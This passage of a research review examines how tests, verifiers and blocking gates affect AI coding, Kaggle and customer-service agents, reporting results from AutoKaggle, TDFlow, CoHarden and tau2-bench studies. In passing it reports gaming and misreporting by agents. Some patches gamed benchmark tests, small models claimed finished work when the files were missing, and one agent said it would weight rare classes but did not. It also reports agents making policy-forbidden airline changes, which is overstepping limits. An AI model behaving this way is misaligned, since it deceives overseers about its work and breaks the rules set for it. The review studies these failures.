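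The printed prompts suggest that the summaries may be less useful than they seem, because the agent doesn't necessarily follow them. In a competition on the sentiment of film reviews, the agent read summaries of three earlier solutions, the best of which used a language model named BERT. It proposed BERT again, despite an instruction not to repeat the same modelling solution. It also said it would give rare classes more weight in training, then wrote code that gave all five classes the same weight. In a competition on types of flower, the summaries listed three image models with scores of 96.3%, 95.2% and 95.0%, and the agent's new draft used the one with the lowest score. These were only early drafts, which the agent could improve later, and two examples can't represent 81 competitions.

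The experiment on summaries does not change the tests, and Grosnit and colleagues report no version of Agent K, in the main text or the appendices, that keeps the stages but removes the tests. Their results therefore don't show how much the test gates contribute, even though Agent K has more of them than most systems.

### AutoKaggle with and without its tests

The other system did have its tests removed. Li, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *AutoKaggle*, divided a competition into six phases:

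1. Understanding the background
2. A first look at the data
3. Data cleaning
4. A closer look at the cleaned data
5. Feature engineering, which means making and selecting the columns a model will learn from
6. Building a model, validating it and predicting

Only the third, fifth and sixth phases have unit tests. The system divides the work among five roles, each with its own prompts. In the main configuration, the Planner, which plans each phase, and the Developer, which writes its code, used GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini handled the reading, reviewing and summarizing.

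The Developer may correct its code up to five times in one pass through a phase, and the harness allows three passes. After three errors, the model reviews the error messages, and if they are similar, it may discard the code and start again. When a pass fails, the next one begins with a new plan that accounts for the failure. If the third pass also fails, the whole run counts as a failure.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of the tests by running their system with and without them on four competitions. The table gives the completion rate, which is the share of runs that ended in a valid submission.

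| Competition | Without unit tests | With unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Spaceship Titanic | 0 | 0.80 |
| House Prices | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Academic Success | 0 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The main experiment used five trials per competition and the ablation otherwise used the same settings, so these averages correspond to 2 successful runs out of 20 without tests and 17 out of 20 with them. Even with so few runs, chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

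### What a valid submission measures

The outcome, however, is close to what the tests check. Li and colleagues count a submission as valid if Kaggle accepts the file and returns a score, with no mismatch in the scale or categories of the predictions. The six tests in the last phase check whether the file exists, whether a program can read it, whether it has duplicate rows, and whether its row count, column names, and index and range of values match Kaggle's sample file. An agent that must pass those tests will naturally produce more files that Kaggle accepts. Slavin's warning about experimenters' own tests applies here too, although Kaggle decides whether to accept the file.

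The ablation provides much weaker evidence on whether the tests improved the predictions. Li and colleagues also report a comprehensive score, the average of the completion rate and the mean score of the successful runs. On Titanic, where the score is the share of passengers whose survival the program predicts correctly, the comprehensive score was 0.478 without tests and 0.888 with them. Factoring out the completion rates leaves an accuracy of about 0.756 for the single run that finished without tests, against an average of 0.776 for the five runs with tests. One run is weak evidence, but on this competition the tests had a far greater effect on whether the agent finished than on how well it predicted.

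The earlier phases have the same kind of test. Li and colleagues argue that tests should confirm that the code handles outliers and missing values correctly. Their cleaning tests check that the table has no missing values, but none checks outliers or whether the filled-in values are sensible. In the printed Titanic run, 177 passengers had no recorded age, and the agent filled the gaps with the median. The missing-value test would also have passed if the agent had used zeros, as the agent in the housing example did for missing prices.

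Tests like these can still matter a lot because each phase depends on files from the one before. The first test in each of the three phases checks whether the expected files exist. Without it, the Developer could finish data cleaning without saving a file under the agreed name, leaving the next phase with nothing to load.

The size of the improvement is also consistent with simple retrying against tests. If the three phases with tests were equally hard and the others never failed, an overall completion rate of 0.10 would mean that each tested phase succeeded about 46% of the time. To reach 0.85 overall, each would have to succeed about 95% of the time, which takes roughly five independent tries with a perfect check. AutoKaggle allows up to fifteen corrections per phase. Retries could therefore explain an improvement this large if the checks rarely make mistakes, and a check on a file's form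 rarely will when the outcome is also judged by the file's form.

Removing the tests also removes the feedback and the blocking. Li and colleagues separated these effects a little in another experiment, which varied the number of corrections the Developer could make. With none allowed, the agent succeeded only once, on Titanic. Allowing five corrections greatly improved the completion rate, but the results levelled off at ten and fifteen, and they concluded that the agent cannot fix some complex errors on its own. A gate that allows no second try was thus about as bad as no tests, as expected from the formula for a single attempt. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent needed the error messages or would have done as well by just trying again.

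### The other parts of AutoKaggle

AutoKaggle also has a library of ready-made functions, such as one that fills missing values and another that removes duplicate rows. On the same four competitions, with the unit tests in place, the completion rate was 0.58 without the library, 0.88 with the cleaning functions, 0.65 with the feature-engineering functions added, and 0.85 with the full library. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the feature-engineering functions, which are complicated to use and hard to debug. Part of the 0.85 completion rate in the ablation of tests therefore depends on code that experts wrote.

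How the model divided the work within a phase also mattered, even though the sequence of phases stayed the same. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1-mini, a reasoning model, in the Planner alone, the share of valid submissions across all eight competitions fell from 0.83 to 0.70. They suspect that o1-mini's plans were too complicated for the Developer to carry out. The runs that did finish had better average scores.

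Li and colleagues also ran AIDE on the same eight competitions with GPT-4o. AutoKaggle made valid submissions in 83% of runs and AIDE in 58%. (The 0.85 in the paper's abstract is the share of runs that produced any submission file, valid or not.) Much of the gap comes from one competition that required predicting several values, where AIDE never produced a file. On the other three recent competitions, AIDE had a higher comprehensive score twice and tied once. So working on one complete script didn't handicap AIDE there, although the comparison is between two whole systems, with only five runs per competition.

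The recent competitions matter because GPT-4o may have seen solutions to the older ones in its training data. Three of the four competitions in the test ablation are older. AutoKaggle's valid submission rate fell from 90% on the older competitions to 75% on the recent ones, which could be due to memorized solutions, harder data or chance. The models are also old now. These gates would help a current model much less if it usually writes a valid file on its first try, so the jump from 0.10 to 0.85 is not a good estimate of their effect today.

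### What later Kaggle agents kept

Later agents mostly kept the division into stages but stopped going through them in one fixed sequence. *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that still separates data exploration, feature engineering and model training. The agent builds a tree in which one set of features can lead to several models, rather than completing each stage only once. It explores high-scoring branches further and merges good ideas from different branches. This addresses a problem that Kulibaba and colleagues see in systems that produce a pipeline in one pass, where a single poor choice of features can spoil everything after it.

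The tests remain too, but people no longer write all of them. One component, the Metric Agent, writes the unit tests for the submission along with the scoring function. Another runs scripts and checks the structure of their output. This partly provides the competition-specific tests that Grosnit and colleagues wanted, but it introduces a risk that hand-written tests avoid. If the model misreads the competition's rules, the same mistake can end up in both the scoring function and the tests that should catch it.

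KompeteAI also reduces the time it takes to find an error. Fully checking a data-science solution may require training a model for hours, and an error near the end forces the agent to restart the training. While the agent debugs, KompeteAI reduces settings such as the number of training rounds, then restores them when the code runs. If the same error keeps coming back, the agent stops debugging and writes new code, much as AutoKaggle's Developer does. A separate model predicts a candidate's final score from its early training results, so the agent can drop weak candidates without training them fully. This prediction works more like a filter than a gate, because a low score ends one branch while the rest of the search continues.

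Kulibaba and colleagues report that evaluation became 6.9 times faster. They also report that their system beat earlier ones, including AIDE, by an average of 3% on MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle competitions for testing agents. As with Agent K, the 3% lead is a result for the whole system, including its search method and the ideas it retrieves from Kaggle notebooks and research papers.

The KompeteAI paper includes a table comparing how seven agents, including AIDE and KompeteAI itself, explore solutions, retrieve outside knowledge, debug code and merge ideas. The table shows that the field's attention had moved to these abilities, and it has no column for tests between stages.

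## Repairing software against tests written by people or by the agent

Kaggle competitions have enough in common that one set of hand-written tests can serve dozens of them. But each bug report describes a different fault in a different program, so a person or the agent itself has to write a new test for each one.

Researchers mostly study this kind of repair on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, in which an agent reads an issue and proposes edits to the code (a patch). The benchmark counts the issue as resolved if the patched project passes tests that the agent normally can't see. These are reproduction tests, which fail until someone fixes the fault, and regression tests, which check that everything else still works. Most experiments use a smaller set, either Lite, which has 300 issues, or Verified, which has 500 that people screened to make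 sure each could be solved from its description alone.

### TDFlow's repair loop

In test-driven development, programmers write a failing test and then write code until it passes. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) applies the second step to software repair. The system takes a set of failing tests and only tries to pass them. Several sub-agents, each with its own prompt and tools, share the work, and the harness decides which one runs next.

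1. The harness runs the tests and sends the failing ones, with their error messages and the issue, to a sub-agent that can read the project but can't edit it or run commands. This sub-agent proposes a patch.
2. If the patch won't apply because it misquotes the surrounding code, another sub-agent corrects the quoted lines and leaves the new code alone.
3. The harness applies the patch and runs all the tests, old and new.
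4. For each test that fails, a separate sub-agent steps through that test in a debugger and writes a report on the cause.
5. The first sub-agent receives the reports, along with every earlier patch and its results, and writes a new patch against the original code.

The loop runs up to ten times. If no patch passes every test, the harness submits the patch that passes the most reproduction tests without breaking a regression test.

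These steps divide up a single attempt, and the only gate is at the end. In the six-stage calculation, that was the wasteful design because the agent had to redo the whole job after any mistake. TDFlow offsets some of the waste by improving the retries, basing each new patch on a diagnosis of why the last one failed.

### Results with the developers' tests

Han and colleagues first gave TDFlow and four other systems the tests that SWE-bench normally hides. All five ran on GPT-4.1 and attempted tasks from SWE-bench Lite.

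| System | How it used the developers' tests | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Tests in the project, names in the prompt | 47.8% |
| ExpeRepair | Tests in the project, names in the prompt | 48.6% |
| SWE-agent | Tests in the project, names in the prompt | 49.0% |
| Agentless | Read the tests, wrote up to 40 patches, ran the tests to pick one | 61.0% |
| TDFlow | Up to ten patches, each informed by reports on earlier failures | 88.8% |

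Every system had tests written by people, and three systems still resolved less than half of the issues, so good tests alone don't explain TDFlow's score. Agentless is the most useful comparison because it used the tests to choose among its patches but gave the model no feedback from them on what to change. TDFlow did much better with at most a quarter as many patches, though at nearly three times the cost per issue ($1.51 against $0.53). The two systems differ in other ways, including how they search the code, so feedback may not account for the whole gap.

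TDFlow's 88.8% rate leaves out 22 issues that Han and colleagues could not run on their infrastructure. If all of those count as failures, the rate is about 82%, still far higher than the others.

On SWE-bench Verified, TDFlow with GPT-5 resolved 94.3% of the issues it could run, or about 86% if the 45 it could not run count as failures. Without the debugging sub-agents, the rate fell from 94.3% to 87.2%.

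The 94.3% is an upper bound because the same tests guided and graded the repairs. Such a gate can't wrongly pass or reject a patch by the benchmark's standard. The only exceptions were patches that gamed the tests, which three engineers found in 7 of 800 runs and Han and colleagues counted as failures. The score therefore measures how often an agent can satisfy a perfect check supplied by someone else, and it isn't comparable with ordinary SWE-bench scores.

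Han and colleagues picture people writing the tests and agents writing the code. Even then, 94.3% is probably optimistic, because SWE-bench takes its tests from the change that fixed the issue. Whoever wrote those tests already knew the solution, whereas someone writing tests in advance would not. Tests for the new behaviour are also not enough without the existing regression tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents saw the benchmark's reproduction tests while they worked, and some of their patches passed those tests but failed regression tests that the experimenters had held back.

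### Results with TDFlow's own tests

TDFlow's score on SWE-bench Verified fell to 68.0% when it had to write its own reproduction tests. (That figure is from the paper's table; its introduction gives 69.8%.) Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the tests and GPT-5 did the repairs. The cost per issue rose from $1.01 to $4.12, partly because the system used iterations trying to satisfy tests that were wrong.

A general-purpose agent did about as well without any such gate. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents and reports that OpenHands with GPT-5 resolved 71.8% of the Verified issues. Han and colleagues blame their system's lower score mainly on its rule against changing a test once it exists. If a test is wrong, a correct patch fails it on every iteration.

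TDFlow resolved 93.3% of the issues for which all of its own tests were valid, meaning that they failed on the original code and passed with the developers' fix. Han and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter whether a person or a model writes a valid test, and that writing tests is the last obstacle to human-level repair.

The 93.3% overstates the benefit of valid tests, because the issues that have them are probably easier. In the experiments in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), an agent working without a reproduction test resolved 68.4% of the issues for which a model had written a valid test, but only 44.5% of those for which the model's test was invalid. An issue clear enough for a model to test correctly is often clear enough to fix. Valid tests may well have helped TDFlow, but it would have achieved part of its high score without them.

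### When the agent decides whether to test

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied what happens when no gate forces the agent to test. They used mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives the model a command line and one sentence of advice about testing edge cases. Six models each attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the issues and resolved 74.4% of them. GPT-5.2 wrote tests for only 2.4% and resolved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote tests for 97.6% and resolved 63.4%.

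Comparing models can't isolate the effect of testing, since a better model may differ in many other ways. Chen and colleagues therefore did another 2,000 runs with four of the models, using a prompt that pushed each one away from its usual testing habit.

| Model | New instruction | Issues where the agent changed its habit as asked | Resolved, before and after | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
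| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in resolved issues is statistically significant. The change in resource use is much clearer, with Kimi K2 Thinking reading about half as much text when it wrote no tests.

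The tests may still have been useful. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and Chen and colleagues say they have not shown the two prompts to be equally effective. Both models that stopped writing tests did slightly worse. Together they failed 113 issues they had previously solved and solved 91 they had previously failed, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment also removed only one form of testing, since an agent that writes no new test files can still run the project's existing tests or try out its patch with a quick command.

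With GPT-5.2, the number of solved issues stayed the same because 27 went from unsolved to solved and another 27 went from solved to unsolved. Since each prompt was run only once, it's impossible to tell whether the tests helped on some issues and hurt on others, or whether two runs of the same prompt would have differed by a similar amount.

### Why the developers' tests helped so much more

The developers' tests helped TDFlow a great deal, while the agents' own tests made little measurable difference in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Both results make sense given what each kind of test adds to the task.

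A developer's test contains facts that the issue may leave out, such as the exact output the program should produce, whereas an agent's test contains only the agent's own reading of the issue. Running the agent's test is useful for seeing what the program does now, but it can't show that the agent has misunderstood what the program should do. If the agent has, its patch and test will probably share the mistake, and the wrong patch will pass. In terms of the false-pass formula, such a test passes wrong patches almost as often as correct ones, so the patches that pass are hardly more likely to be correct than unchecked ones.

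Three studies found agents in this position:

- *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* had one agent write a patch and a reproduction test in the same run. Both were wrong on 19.9% of the issues, compared with the 10.6% expected if the two kinds of error were independent. Some of that overlap must come from hard issues, on which any agent would get both wrong. But of the 166 issues that the agent failed to resolve, 80 had a valid test alongside the wrong patch. The agent had seen its test pass and stopped.
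- Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 issues that needed no more than ten changed lines and that none of their 19 agents solved. The best agents found the right file every time, and their patches passed their own tests. In one case, a chart's resolution doubled whenever the user saved and reloaded it on certain Mac screens. The agent edited four files that control the display, while the developers' fix was three lines in the code that saves the chart.
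- Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TDD-Agent*, had agents write tests, then code, and then revise both. Most of the final failures passed the agent's own tests and failed the project's.

The tests that Chen and colleagues studied also could not block anything. The agent decided whether to write a test, what counted as passing and when to stop. Many of the files were not really checks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about five assertions (statements that fail if a condition is false) per resolved issue, and about 20 print statements, which only display a value for the model to interpret. These files resemble a programmer's informal experiments with the code more than the gates in the housing job.

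Other evidence on optional testing is hard to interpret. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that, across 19 agents, those that spent a larger share of their steps on testing resolved more issues (a correlation of 0.50), but stronger models may both test more and resolve more issues. One agent resolved 78% of issues with almost no testing. Chen and colleagues found that agents ran their own tests more often on issues they failed to resolve (6.45 times on average) than on those they resolved (4.82), probably because they kept testing when they were stuck.

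### Which model-written tests help

A model-written test can still help an agent, provided the test is strict enough. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* describes a bug in the mathematics library SymPy, which left out brackets when printing certain fractions. One model-written test required the exact correct output, while another required only that the output differ from the known wrong one. Both were valid by the usual standard, since they failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix. But the looser test also accepted a patch that simplified the fraction away without fixing the printing.

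To measure this across many issues, the researchers had a model write plausible but wrong patches. For each test, they counted the patches that passed it but would have failed the developers' tests. They called a valid test lax if this count was at or above the median and rigorous if it was below. Then they gave each test to a repair agent running on GPT-5-mini and compared the agent's results on the same issues with and without the test.

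| Type of test | Cases | Resolved without it | Resolved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Invalid (rejects the developers' fix) | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

All of the benefit came from the rigorous tests, and the invalid ones did harm. An average over all model-written tests therefore mixes gains, losses and no effect, which may partly explain why encouraging agents to write tests in general changed so little.

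But this sorting uses the developers' fix and tests, which don't exist when a bug is new. The same researchers built CoHarden, which tries to do without them. The agent writes its reproduction test before any patch, so the test can't copy the patch's assumptions. In later rounds, a model deliberately writes wrong variations of the current patch, and the agent learns which ones its test fails to catch and tightens the test.

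On 433 of the Verified issues, CoHarden with GPT-5-mini resolved 69.4%, compared with 61.4% for an agent that wrote the test and the patch together. Several extra rounds of ordinary self-revision reached only 63.8%, so the gain didn't come just from more attempts. Both new parts were needed for the gain, since the rate fell to 62.4% without the test-first step and to 61.0% without the tightening.

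*ReProAgent* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that locates the bug, analyses its cause, plans a test and then writes it. The agent produced valid tests for 70.3% of the issues in a version of SWE-bench Verified adapted for test writing. With these tests, existing repair systems running on Qwen3-Coder resolved more of the 500 issues: SWE-agent went from 317 to 327 and Agentless from 188 to 201. A simple repair loop that used the tests as feedback gained more, from 194 to 226, but it had up to five tries, while the version without feedback had one.

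Their ablation also measures the effects of splitting the task and of feedback separately, which few experiments do. With Qwen3-Coder, the full system wrote valid tests for 60.05% of the issues. Removing any one of the three preparatory stages lowered that to between 55.89% and 57.74%. When the agent could no longer run its test, review the result and revise, the rate fell to 22.86%.

Tests can be useful even if they don't lead to more fixes. In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to write a fix and a test together for each of 120 bugs at Google. They report that it wrote tests for at least as many bugs as a specialized test-writing agent, with no loss of plausible fixes. Google's developers wanted a test in each patch because it gave them more confidence in the change.

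### Telling the agent to test first

A simpler approach is to instruct the agent to use test-driven development without changing the harness. Trials in 2026 found small or inconsistent effects.

Yu and colleagues told three models to write tests before the solution on 224 short programming problems, which raised their success rates by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. Their full agent can revise both its code and its tests for up to ten rounds. With GPT-5-mini, it completed 78.24% of a benchmark of 455 functions missing from real projects. Versions that wrote no tests, could not change their tests or made only one attempt all scored 72.09% or less. This supports Han and colleagues' explanation of TDFlow's weak score with its own tests. If an agent's first test is often wrong, it's better to let the agent correct it, even though a test that the agent can rewrite is a much weaker gate.

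In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) also measured how often patches broke tests that had previously passed. They ran a small model, compressed to fit on consumer hardware, on 100 Verified issues. Test-first instructions left the share of issues resolved at 31% but raised the share of previously passing tests broken from 6.08% to 9.94%. When the agent also received a file listing which existing tests covered which code, the share of tests broken fell to 1.82%, and the agent resolved 29% of issues. Alonso and colleagues conclude that agents need to know which tests to run more than they need a procedure.

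That advice is sensible, and it fits the rest of the evidence, because people wrote the existing tests. But a handful of issues produced most of these differences. On one Django issue the test-first agent broke all 352 tests and the plain agent broke 4, a difference larger than the total gap between the two agents. Two issues account for 390 of the 407 broken tests that the file of existing tests appeared to prevent, and on one of those two the agent submitted no patch. At least one test broke in 30.2% of the plain agent's patches and in 33.3% of the patches from each of the other two.

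*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) surveys this literature and includes two trials of "skills", files of written instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. One test-driven skill raised the pass rate from 21.4% to 28.6% on 14 tasks, and another lowered it from 80% to 70% on ten, a difference of one task in each trial.

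The survey also describes an experiment on whether models follow the tests they are given. The experimenters kept the test inputs the same but changed the expected outputs to fit a different rule, then checked whether the model's code changed to match. Qwen3.6-27B followed the rule every time when it was stated in words, but switched correctly in 60.6% of cases when only the tests conveyed it. So a model may not infer the intended behaviour even from a correct test written by an independent source, and people who write tests for an agent should probably describe that behaviour too.

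### Newer models

Newer models resolve more issues without any special harness, so a harness has less to add. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared SWE-agent and OpenHands running on the same Claude models and found a gap of 19.4 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 with Claude 4 Sonnet. The best of their 19 agents, which used Claude Opus 4.5, resolved 79.2% of the Verified issues.

The gain from CoHarden has held up better than that trend would suggest. On the 433 issues, CoHarden raised the rate from 70.0% to 76.2% with GPT-5.4 and from 70.8% to 78.7% with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with the same agent writing its test and patch together. That baseline may be weak, though. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 74.4% of the full 500 issues in the bare harness that Chen and colleagues used, so some of CoHarden's gain may only recover what the model lost by having to write a test and a patch at once.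 With Claude Opus 4.5, CoHarden also cost $18.07 per issue, against $13.99 for the baseline.

Stronger models have come out since, and as scores rise, flaws in SWE-bench's tests make the remaining differences harder to interpret. The best of these agents scored about 79%, while TDFlow scored 94.3% with the developers' tests. That gap is a rough upper limit on what better checks could have added for models of that generation. The limit is generous because TDFlow could also see from the developers' tests what the grading required.

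## Checks that record an error, prompt a correction or stop the agent

Suppose the stage 2 test in the housing job finds 800 blank prices. The harness can log the error and start stage 3 anyway. It can send the error back to the agent, allow a few more tries, and then start stage 3 even if the test still fails. Or it can hold back stage 3 until the test passes, and end the run if it never does. The repair systems in the last section differed in how they handled failures as well as in their tests. TDFlow submits its best patch after ten failed rounds, so failed tests delay submission but don't prevent it. To measure what blocking adds, an experimenter has to keep the check the same and change only what follows a failure.

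Two experiments from 2026 come close, but their agents do customer service for an airline or a shop instead of writing software. The agents talk to a simulated customer and use ready-made tools to look up and change records. Both experiments use the benchmark tau2-bench, which compares the final database with the correct one.

### Fixed rules in front of an airline agent

The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the written policy forbids, and report no error. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of a GPT-4o mini agent's failures were silent in this way. They placed four short programs between the agent and the tools. Each program reads the proposed change and the current database and checks one rule, for example that the number of passengers on a booking can't change. If the change breaks the rule, the program blocks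 it and gives the agent the reason in place of the tool's usual reply, so the agent can try something else.

Over 50 tasks with five runs each, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A replication with 15 new runs per task found almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the gain in the first experiment came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where success rose by 19.2 percentage points. On the other 24 tasks it rose by 5.0 points, which could be chance. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, the gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6% over the same number of runs, but that test was not replicated.

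Nearly all the benefit of the five gates that Reddy and colleagues tested came from the cancellation gate. It rejected 161 changes, all correctly, while the baggage gate rejected 42, 40 of them wrongly. When the gates were removed one at a time, the success rate fell only without the cancellation gate. Removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points, including the passenger gate, whose nine rejections were all correct. Differences this small may be noise, but a correct rejection can fail to help. On one task, the agent kept running into the same rejection and failed all five runs.

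The gates also did not help where the tools already refused forbidden changes. On eight shop tasks with such tools, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 when the gates were added, largely because a bug in a gate blocked corrected retries.

This experiment compares a gate with no gate, so it can't separate the effects of the check, the message and the block. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of the recovery may come from the message. But the block probably mattered a good deal, because a message that arrives after a wrongful cancellation is too late to save the task. An agent that writes a bad function can usually edit the file again. The result may therefore overstate how much blocking would help in most coding work, and apply better when a coding agent deletes data or publishes a release.

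### Four responses to the same verdict

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested the possible responses separately. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, checked each database change the agent drafted against the policy and the recent conversation. Im ran 90 airline and shop tasks three times with each of two agent models, for 540 runs in each of four settings.

| Setting | What follows a failed check | Reported outcome |
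|---|---|---|
| No gate | There is no check | The agent made a forbidden change in 11.1% of runs |
| Record | The harness logs the failure and the change goes ahead | No separate rate |
| Correct | The agent sees the objection and redrafts up to twice, then its last draft goes ahead | No separate rate |
| Block | As above, but a draft that still fails never runs, and the run ends with a handover to a human | No significant difference from no gate |

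The statistical tests compare only the first and last settings, so they can't show whether correction works as well as blocking. In the recording setting, the agent never receives the check's result, so any difference from having no gate would be due to chance.

Even the comparison of the first and last settings reveals little about the block itself, because the block ended only 15 runs and the agents in the last setting mostly received corrections. The closest result to a benefit was on airline tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, where the agent made a forbidden change only without the gate in 11 pairs of runs and only with it in 4. The strongest trend was against the gate. On shop tasks with GPT-4.1, the agent succeeded only without the gate in 17 pairs and only with it in 4 (p = 0.24 after correction for the eight tests). A run succeeded if the agent made a change when the task called for one and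 made none otherwise.

A plausible cause of the shop results is that the gate had almost nothing to prevent and plenty of correct work to reject, since agents without gates made forbidden changes in only 0.8% of shop runs. Im also traced two false rejections to a flaw in the harness, which passed only the first 800 characters of each message to the checking model. In one run the order was still pending, but its status began at character 950 and was cut off. The checking model therefore rejected a legitimate change five times, and the harness then ended the run.

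In the other run, the shortened conversation no longer included the record of the customer's identity check. After three rejections, the agent gave up on a legitimate cancellation and return without the harness blocking anything. The same could happen in the correction setting, so letting the last draft through doesn't fully protect a run from a bad check.

The two experiments used the same airline domain but got very different results. Their agents and measures also differ, but the most likely explanation is the quality of the checks. A program that looks up a booking in the database can get the facts the check depends on, while a model reading a shortened transcript may not have them.

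### Refusing finished work

A harness can also apply its check once, after the work is over. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) describes such a check on shop tasks. The final verifier rejected 61% of the wrong outcomes and 17% of the correct ones. With these rejections, 21% of the runs ended with a false claim of success, compared with 57% if the harness had ignored them.

The gate reduced the number of correct outcomes from 92 to 76 out of 229, because without retries it could block correct outcomes but not produce new ones. Among the outcomes that passed, the share that were correct rose from 40% to 58%. Whether that is worth losing 16 correct outcomes depends on how much harm a wrong result would do.

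### Retries and feedback in coding agents

Coding harnesses differ in how strictly they block an agent after a failed check. In *ExecCritic* (2026), the harness returns failed tests to the agent, but the agent may submit its patch even if a test still fails. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a much stricter design for agents that write machine-checked proofs about programs. The harness returns a rejected proof with feedback and records a failure after 30 tries. A hard block makes sense there because a proof checker very rarely accepts a wrong proof.

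The more careful experiments on code have separated the effect of retrying from the effect of feedback. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small models 378 short Python problems and up to eight retries on each one they failed. The retries differed only in what the model saw. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Model size (parameters) | No retry | Retry from the original prompt | Retry with the failed program and a notice that it was wrong | Retry with the failed program and the test output |
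|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

Simply asking the model again helped at least as much as giving it test output, though test output seems to help a great deal when compared with no retry. Test output also had no measurable benefit over a bare notice that the program had failed. Models that saw their failed program often wrote nearly the same one again (33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh), which is the repeated mistake described in the probability section.

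In an experiment with even smaller models, the facts from a failed test helped only enough to undo the harm of showing the model its failed program. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, took 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Four more tries solved 26 cases when the model started afresh, 8 when it saw its failed program, and 26 when it saw both the program and the test facts. For programs that control robots, *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) reports that feedback about the wrong type of failure worked about as well as feedback about the right one.

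These results may not apply to current coding agents. Seeing a failed program hurt Verma's models less as the models improved, and at 7 billion parameters the conditions did not differ significantly. A short exercise also states nearly everything the model needs to know, whereas in a large project the model can learn much of it only by running tests. In *SWE-Test* (2026), coding agents had to find an input that makes a program run a particular branch of its code. With feedback from a verifier, they reached the right function in 75.2% of trials and succeeded in 48.4% of those. Without feedback, the rates were 62.6% and 30.8%. Multiplying the two rates gives success in about 36% of all trials with feedback and 19% without.

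That gain includes the benefit of further attempts after a failure, so it isn't due to information alone. Feedback also helps only if it changes what the agent does. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) found that commercial repair agents changed their code after running it in 49.2% of cases (67.5% for Claude Code and 31.0% for Codex). Some of the other patches were already correct, and in the remaining cases the output didn't lead the agent to try again.

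### Refusing to let the agent finish

Refusing an agent's claim that it has finished can force it to attempt work it would otherwise skip. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, studied this with a model of about two billion parameters on tasks that mix code, files and research. Models this small often claim to have finished when the files don't exist. The harness checks that the agent has done some work, that the tests pass, that the files it mentions exist and that it has completed its plan. If a check fails, the harness refuses the claim and tells the agent what to do next.

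On 18 tasks not used in the design, the average score was 0.861 with all the controls, 0.755 without the four checks, and 0.710 when Wang and Huang also removed a reminder to update the task list. Harnesses that lacked these checks stayed about as far behind when the prompt told the model to verify every required file. AutoKaggle's tests probably helped in a similar way, by keeping runs going until they had produced a valid file.

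The refusal comes with advice, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the block either. It shows that telling the model to check is a poor substitute for a harness that runs the check, at least for a model this weak. A stronger model that already checks its files before stopping would gain less from the harness.

### Checking only the doubtful steps

Running a unit test takes little compute, but asking a model to judge each step of a long run can use more compute than the run itself. In *SWE-Verifier*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score each action a coding agent proposes. The agent runs the action if the score is high. Otherwise, it proposes alternatives and the small model picks one. Some action always runs, so the check never stops the agent.

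On the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, this raised the share that MiniMax-M2.7 resolved from 75.47% to 77.20%, at 9% higher cost. The small model triggered a request for alternatives at only 3.43% of steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share rose from 72.60% to 74.27%, at 13% higher cost. Each gain is eight or nine issues, which is close to the spread between repeated runs, though the improvement in both models strengthens the evidence. The cost figures exclude the cost of running the small model.

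Comparing alternatives at every step cost two to four times as much as no checking. The best result was 76.40% with MiniMax-M2.7, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained almost nothing. In single trial runs, Zou and colleagues also varied where they placed the checks. Checking the steps where the agent finishes its work gave 76.6%, while checking every fifth step gave 75.0%, slightly worse than no checks. When they told the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked for varied ones, the rate fell to 70.2%. A check can therefore do harm by changing how the agent works, even when it doesn't block any action.

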